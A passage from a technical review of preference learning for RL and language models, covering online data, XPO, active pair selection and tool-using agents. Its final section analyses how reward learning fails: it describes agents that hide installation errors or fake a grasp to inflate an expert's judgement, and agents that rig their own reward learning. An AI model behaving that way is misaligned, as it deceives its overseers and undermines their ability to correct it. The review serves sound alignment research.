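| After every 10 training steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| After every training step | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Fresh replies helped on both kinds of task, but they did not have to come from the latest model. On the maths problems, updating the copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. Less frequent updates let a system write many replies at once. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that many methods described as online already collect their comparisons in batches.

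*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that fresh replies help mostly on tasks with a correct answer, such as maths, and make little difference on open-ended ones, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues saw a gain of 30 points on open-ended requests. The result may depend on who wrote the fixed replies. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, the starting model wrote them, so they contained only the kind of replies it already produced. A fixed set from several stronger models could contain better replies than the model can yet write. The stage of training may matter too, since *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) finds that the kind of data a model needs changes during training.

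Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report the largest reduction in the number of labels needed, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on synthetic labels from a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their algorithm matched an offline method that used 200,000. They also project that a million labels would match a billion used offline, but this extrapolates well beyond the 200,000 training prompts they had.

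This comparison changed several things at once. The new algorithm updates both models after every 64 answers, uses a measure of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which replies to compare, and adds a small positive constant to every training signal. Without that constant, performance eventually collapsed during online training. The algorithm also keeps a separate reward model, and the versions Asghari and colleagues tried without one were not competitive. In their basic online version, the language model trains on four pairs for every answer, one judged by the simulated expert and three scored only by the reward model.

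### Exploratory Preference Optimization

In ordinary iterated collection, exploration is undirected, so a good reply that the starting model almost never writes may never appear. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved how bad this can be. In their example there are only two possible replies, yet iterated DPO has a fixed chance of staying clearly short of the best policy for

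½ exp(1/(8β))

rounds. That is about 260 rounds when β is 0.02 and about 134,000 when β is 0.01.

Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to DPO. In each round the current model writes one reply and the starting model writes another, ỹᵢ, and the expert compares them. The next model minimises

α Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ) + the DPO loss on all comparisons so far,

where α sets the strength of the bonus. The extra term rewards the model for making the starting model's replies less likely. Since the probabilities of all replies add up to one, other replies have to become more likely.

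The reason this counts as optimism lies in a property of the best policy. For every reply y to a prompt, that policy satisfies

β log [π(y)/π₀(y)] = r(y) − V,

where V is the highest value achievable on the prompt, after a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lowering π(y) for an ordinary reply, while its reward stays the same, therefore amounts to assuming a higher V. The model behaves as if something better than the ordinary reply exists.

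Suppose the starting model writes reply X 90% of the time and reply Y 10% of the time, and the expert has never seen Y. Let β be 0.5 and the reward of X be zero. If Y's reward is also zero, the best policy still writes X 90% of the time, and V is 0. If Y's reward is 1, the best policy writes X 55% of the time, and V is 0.25. Both policies fit the existing answers equally well, so DPO does not distinguish between them. The bonus favours the policy with the higher V, which writes Y 45% of the time, so the expert soon judges Y. If Y is bad, the new comparisons make it less likely again.

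The optimistic algorithms with proven regret bounds follow the same principle, but they have to search for an uncertain pair of policies. XPO needs only a small change to existing code. Its guarantee does not depend exponentially on 1/β, but it still depends exponentially on the reward range.

Xie and colleagues tested XPO with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model over three rounds of collection. Two other groups have since compared XPO with the same kind of iterated DPO. Chen, Chen and colleagues did so in the AlpacaEval comparison described earlier, where XPO was the method with a bonus for uncertain rewards. Li, Oh and Li (2025) did so in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*.

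| Experiment | Test | Iterated DPO | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Xie and colleagues | Arena-Hard | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| Chen, Chen and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1% | 38.2% |
| Chen, Chen and colleagues | New prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| Li and colleagues, Mistral | New prompts | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| Li and colleagues, Llama | New prompts | 73.1% | 72.4% |

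XPO is usually ahead, but never by more than 2.3 points, and Xie and colleagues warn that rerunning with a different random seed can change the win rate by three or four points. Chen, Chen and colleagues also found that XPO's replies were slightly longer. They attribute this to the bonus, which lowers the probability of the starting model's replies and so tends to favour long ones.

Li and colleagues proved that, under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common general form of such bonuses does not change the policies that training produces. XPO's bonus, as Xie and colleagues implemented it, does not have this problem. Li and colleagues then designed a wider family of bonuses that push hardest towards replies the starting model rarely writes. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead bases the bonus on how uncertain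 the reward gap between two replies remains after past comparisons.

On ordinary requests, Li and colleagues' new bonuses beat iterated DPO by only one to three points. The gain was larger when they trained on about 12,000 maths problems that their starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. The model trained with the bonuses solved about 62% of test problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 56.9% for the model trained with DPO. A bonus for unfamiliar replies seems to be most useful when the starting model seldom writes good replies.

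### Random Is Hard to Beat

Once the model has written several replies, the algorithm can also choose which pair to have judged. The evidence on this choice was mixed for robots and games. For language models, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test, comparing random pairs with active selection in iterated DPO.

The selection rule first ranks prompts by entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and keeps the highest-ranked. Entropy is estimated from how improbable the model's own replies are on average. From the remaining prompts, the rule selects the pairs of replies with the largest gap in the current model's implied reward, which DPO defines as β log [π(y)/π₀(y)].

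The tests used four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples of each. Each run used 10,000 labelled pairs four times each, in 625 updates on batches of 64 pairs. The judges included DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model; Skywork, which is stronger; Beaver, which was trained for safety; and three versions of GPT-5. The GPT-5 judges compared two replies to a request on criteria such as helpfulness and accuracy, and returned only the number of the better reply. Oh and colleagues measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's, and averaged three runs per setting.

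With the largest model and the strongest judges, the win rates on general instructions were as follows.

| Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

The actively trained model did no better than the model it started from under two of the three judges. GPT-5-mini also judged the three smaller models on harmlessness, and random selection again did better than active selection, by 85.1% to 66.4% for Qwen3-1.7B.

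Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of prompts, judge and model. Active selection led by two points or less in four of the other ten. In the remaining six, some runs under random selection had collapsed into useless text, which lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by more than nine points on average. Active selection prevented this in four of the six, so Oh and colleagues suggest that it may make fragile training more stable. But it failed to do so in the other two, and in a further setting, with Llama and DeBERTa on general instructions, only the runs using active selection collapsed.

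Active selection also lengthened each cycle of collecting answers and updating the model from 9 seconds to 181. The extra computing time might be worthwhile if it spared a physician some questions, but in these tests it did not reduce the number needed. Oh and colleagues tried only one selection rule, and no model above seven billion parameters, so other rules or larger models could behave differently.

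### What is left for selection to gain

Oh and colleagues attribute their result to pretraining. A pretrained model can already write relevant replies in many styles, and preference training mostly changes how often each style appears, so random pairs of the model's replies are already useful questions to put to the expert.

This limits how much selection can help. As a rough example, an untrained game agent may produce a clear difference in only one pair out of twenty, so a perfect selector could avoid 95% of the questions. If eight out of ten pairs from a language model are informative, and about equally so, it could avoid only 20%. Selection should therefore matter more when the pool of replies is more uneven.

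The best recent evidence for active selection comes from such a pool. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected replies to every prompt from 30 models in 12 families. An ensemble predicted each reply's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction, and a selection rule then picked two replies. A large language model scored both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the ensemble trained on these scores before the next batch. To compare selection rules, the researchers used each rule's dataset to train an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points.

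| Rule for choosing the two replies | Average of four benchmarks | Reward-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Best reply under each of two random draws of the rewards | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Best reply under one draw, worst under another | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

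With either of the two rules that select for wide gaps, 5,000 to 10,000 answers gave better fine-tuned models than 60,000 answers about random pairs. Reward models required about 40,000 answers.

The third rule in the table did worse than random selection, even though it works like dueling posterior sampling, which has a proven regret bound. An algorithm that keeps regret low ends up comparing two good replies. But a bad reply harms nobody here, and it is useful in DPO training as a clear example of what to avoid.

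The rule in the last row always treats the larger Qwen model's reply as the better one. It uses no answers from the judge, yet it gave the highest average on the four benchmarks. Much of the gain from wide gaps may therefore come from learning to write like strong models and unlike weak ones, which requires little information about a particular expert's preferences. However, this rule did badly at training reward models, where the rules that used the judge's answers did much better.

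*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the opposite intuition, that near-ties are the most informative pairs because their answers are the least certain. The two views are partly about different aims. Answers about near-ties can show where the expert's preference changes, while answers about wide gaps are more reliable and give DPO a stronger contrast. But wide gaps also produced the best reward models in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, so different aims don't fully explain the disagreement.

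Nor does the preference for wide gaps explain why Oh and colleagues found no benefit, since the second stage of their rule also favors wide gaps. They drew all their replies from the model being trained, which leaves less contrast between replies, and estimated the gap from that model's own probabilities. Melikidze and colleagues used replies from 30 different writers and estimated the gap with a separate ensemble trained on the judge's answers. These differences suggest trying to widen the range of replies first, and only then choosing carefully among them.

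### When the model talks to users and calls tools

Once a model holds a conversation or uses tools, its next state depends on what a user writes or a program returns, so the dynamics are unknown again. The expert also has to judge a whole trajectory of messages, tool calls and results.

Xie and colleagues believe that the DPO objective is unsuitable without changes when chance affects the outcome, because the equation linking a policy's probabilities to the reward of each trajectory no longer holds. Suppose an agent can buy a standard ticket, with a reward of 1, or try a discount site, which yields a ticket with a reward of 10 in 30% of attempts and nothing in the rest. Trying the site is the better choice, since its average reward is 3. But under the Bradley-Terry model, an expert who compares one run of each kind will prefer the standard ticket 51% of the time, because the site usually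 fails.

DPO compares only the probabilities of the agent's own actions. The probability of the site's response cancels out of the ratio π/π₀, so DPO treats lucky and unlucky attempts the same and would learn a slight preference for the standard ticket. A reward model that scores the results could reflect how much better the discounted ticket is, and training over many runs would average out the luck.

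The judge's instructions matter for the same reason. A judge told to look only at the result will mark down a sensible attempt that happened to fail. Judging the decisions instead requires the full record of tool calls and responses, because the judge has to know what the agent could have known at each step. Without that record, the judge also can't tell whether the agent looked up a fare or made it up.

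## How the loop can learn the wrong objective

Some failures disappear when the expert judges newer behaviour. This stopped the endless volleys in Pong and the reward delusions in DeepMind's robot recordings, but it doesn't help if the expert can't see the mistake or the learner misinterprets the answers.

### When the expert sees less than the agent

In one of the 2017 experiments with short clips, people tried to train a simulated robot to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. Without the lines, people comparing more clips would have kept rewarding the same behavior.

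*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes such cases mathematically. The expert sees only part of a trajectory and has beliefs about the rest, so the expert's answers depend on the average reward under those beliefs. A learner that assumes the expert sees the whole trajectory mistakes this average for the true reward.

In the main example, an agent installs software and the expert reads only the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4, a failure with a visible error −2, and a hidden failure −3 because the user has to discover it unaided. Half of all attempts succeed. If the program doesn't appear in the log, the expert assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to the agent never having tried to install it.

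| Action | True average reward | Average reward as the expert judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't install | 0 | −3p |
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2 − 1.5p |

If p is below two thirds, the agent learns to hide errors. More answers from the expert only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. An expert who knew that the agent always hides errors would set p to 1 and correctly value this policy at 0.5.

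Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent looks better because the expert overestimates it more. The opposite fault is overjustification, where the agent gives up real reward so that the expert won't underestimate it. To prove that the installation worked, for example, it may print a long log that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues proved that if each state always looks the same to the expert, and the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, then that policy has at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that looks worse.

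One remedy is to tell the learner what the expert sees and believes. In four tests with a simulated expert, the ordinary method never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the expert's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the answers did not determine the best policy, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. In that test, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. The answers revealed only an average over the two cases, so a reward function that strongly favours hiding could fit all of them. In the long-log example, the answers are sufficient once the learner knows the expert's beliefs. But those beliefs differ between people and are hard to specify, so it is usually simpler to give the expert a better view.

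### When people judge the decisions

Even an expert who sees everything may answer differently from how the learner assumes. Most methods assume that people compare two clips by the total reward collected in each. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a door, and both clips start five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other it takes two steps away. The total is −2 in both, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, although most people would prefer the first.

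Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. They call this regret. When chance plays no part, it is

regret = V*(start) − [reward in the clip + V*(end)],

where V*(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from state s. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting regret in place of reward in the logistic formula gives a 98% chance that the expert prefers the first clip.

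When outcomes depend on chance, regret compares each action's average value with that of the best action, so luck doesn't affect it. In the ticket example, an expert who judged by regret would prefer the discount site 88% of the time, even on runs where it returned nothing.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, including the dollar value of everything in it. They collected 1,812 usable answers from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the usual model, compared with 0.69 for predicting even odds on every pair. With about 180 answers or more, both models led to near-optimal policies. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. The team had added some pairs to help the usual model, which otherwise did worse than acting at random.

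The wrong model can still produce good behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if people judge by regret, the fitted function measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. In the door example, a step towards the door scores 0 and a step away scores −2. A robot that maximises this score still goes to the door, and it learns faster because it gets feedback on every choice.

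The risk comes from the missing zero point. The fit might just as well give 1.5 for a step towards the door and −0.5 for a step away. The robot then earns one point per round trip by pacing back and forth, and it never goes through the door. In 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, Knox and colleagues compared using the fitted function as a reward with taking the action it scores highest. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of them the sign of the best loop's total reward predicted which approach did better.

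Asking about some clips that continue past the end of a run, where every step is worth zero, reduces this problem because the answers help set the zero point. In the grid tasks, this moved the scores closer to the right level, but not all the way.

Other errors remain no matter how many answers the expert gives. Suppose a gamble wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability, and the safe choice gives 0. An error-free expert who judges outcomes ranks winning above the safe choice and the safe choice above losing. The ranking would be the same if the win were worth 9, so it can't show that the gamble is the better choice in the first case and the worse one in the second. An expert who judged by regret, meaning how far each choice falls short of the best one, would prefer the gamble in the first case and the safe choice in the second. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited error-free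 answers based on regret always identify the best policies, provided the learner also assumes that the expert judges by regret.

### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried changing people's answers to fit the preference model instead of changing the model. They used the delivery game again and taught all participants its true rewards. Some participants saw each clip's reward or regret on screen, which is impossible when the reward is unknown. Others were taught to calculate one of the two, then gave their preferences in either the same game or a new one. For a third group, only the wording of the question changed, to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

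| Change | Intended basis for answers | Did answers move towards it? | Effect on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values on screen | Reward in the clip | Yes | Better |
| Values on screen | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training, same game | Reward in the clip | Yes | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training, new game | Reward in the clip | Yes | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | No | Better |
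| New question | Reward in the clip | Slightly | Better |
| New question | Regret | Not significantly | Better |

People can therefore adjust how they answer, but doing so doesn't always improve the result. After training in the same game, people followed the reward-in-the-clip rule more closely, yet their answers produced worse reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the rule fails to identify the reward. They also suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. In a version of the game with random outcomes, neither new question significantly moved answers towards its target model, and one significantly moved them towards the other model. Apart from the on-screen test, each condition had only nine or ten participants.

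Asking more questions can't show which model is right when the reward is unknown. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong that, without further assumptions, we can't infer both a person's values and their way of choosing from their choices. Knox's team could compare the two models only because they had taught people the reward.

### Features that merely accompany good behaviour

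A reward model can also predict the expert's answers for the wrong reasons. Suppose a robot feeds a patient, and the spoon approaches the mouth from the front in nearly every recorded run. Let d be the spoon's position in centimeters relative to the mouth, positive in front and negative behind. The rewards −d and −|d| then agree on nearly all the recorded runs. But when the spoon is 10 cm behind the mouth, −d is 10 and −|d| is −10, so a robot trained on −d moves the spoon past the patient's face.

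In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this error in a simulated feeding task. They recorded an expert policy with different amounts of random action and used a program that knew the true reward to label every pair of runs. They then trained a neural reward model on up to 52,326 comparisons, tested it on 1,770 comparisons of new runs, and trained a policy for a million steps. The table gives averages over three runs, with accuracy figures for the largest training set.

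| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 | Success, 52,326 | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% or less | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

With 780 comparisons, the scratching policy never succeeded. The failing policies scored higher on the learned rewards than the successful ones did, so poor training does not explain the low success rates. On the learned reward for the feeding task, for example, the policy trained on that reward scored 277 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 124. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Faster movement had correlated with slightly higher reward in the recordings, and the spinning was far faster than any movement in them.

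*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats reward confusion as a form of causal confusion, in which a model relies on a chance correlation in its data. It mentions a related case from the game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin.

Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching policy but did not help with feeding, where the reward model needs the misleading input, the spoon's position. Scratching improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues gave the reward model a signal that a scratch had occurred. Missing inputs can be just as harmful. In a separate feeding test, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model had no information about the food, even though a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same limited inputs.

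In principle, further questions can repair this kind of error. An expert who compares a run that leaves the spoon behind the patient's head with one that brings it to the mouth will reject the first. Tien and colleagues tried this by adding comparisons of the latest policy's runs across 50 rounds, but the policies remained poor. They describe the test as preliminary, and adjusted the existing reward model each round instead of training a new one. Cabi and colleagues improved their robot policies through rounds of correction. New questions can rule out a shortcut once the agent has used it, but the next policy may use a different one.

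### When the agent can influence what it learns

In the cases so far, the agent exploits an objective that the learner has already got wrong. An agent that plans ahead could also steer the learning towards an objective that is easier to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that limit this steering.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy can't change the average reward function it expects to learn. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions merely help it discover those facts.

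In the paper's simplest example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker earns 10 points if banking is the goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1 point if medicine is the goal. Whether the process meets the conditions depends on what the parents might say.

| Possible answers | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
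|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the first case, asking either parent reveals the same fact. In the second, the child can't favour banking on average, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career. In the third, the child picks the easier goal by asking the mother. The child would do this even if asking her lost the child one point under both goals, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1.

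Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also proved a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same optimal behaviour, though the counterpart may be defined over a larger set of environments. An unriggable process can still be unsafe. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess and gives it the goal of winning for that side. If the agent can swap the two goals before the toss, each goal still has a probability of one half, but the agent now achieves its goal by losing, which is much easier.

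More opportunities to ask don't help if the agent expects a higher score from not asking. In one grid-world test, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and the agent had this information, but its objective gave the two careers equal weight until it asked. It avoided the parents and went for the money, expecting 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points after the penalty for one step. Under the doctor's reward function, it scored −0.1, whereas fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

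The Bayesian methods, such as programming by feedback, are uninfluenceable if the expert's preferences are fixed and the model of the answers is correct. Suppose a robot thinks the expert is equally likely to prefer the kitchen or the balcony, and the expert answers correctly 70% of the time. After one answer, the probability it assigns to the kitchen will be either 70% or 30%, with equal chance, so the average stays at 50%. In the fake grasp example, the model of the answers is wrong, because the robot can win approval whether or not it holds the object.

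Christiano et al.'s system and PEBBLE do not meet the condition in general, since the policy determines which clips the expert can judge and the reward model may generalise differently depending on the clips. But their policies train on the current reward model's scores and get no reward for changing the next reward model, so they have less incentive to steer it than the agents in Armstrong et al.'s analysis. Offline methods such as Sim-OPRL limit steering further, because the agent takes no actions in the real system while the expert is answering.

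As a general repair, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what the expert would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In the grid world, the default was to walk to the mother, so the right career was whatever she would say. The agent that knew she would say "doctor" then went straight for the stethoscope. But the designer has to define the default and the meaning of the answers in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", including loops in which people step in to correct a faulty reward model.
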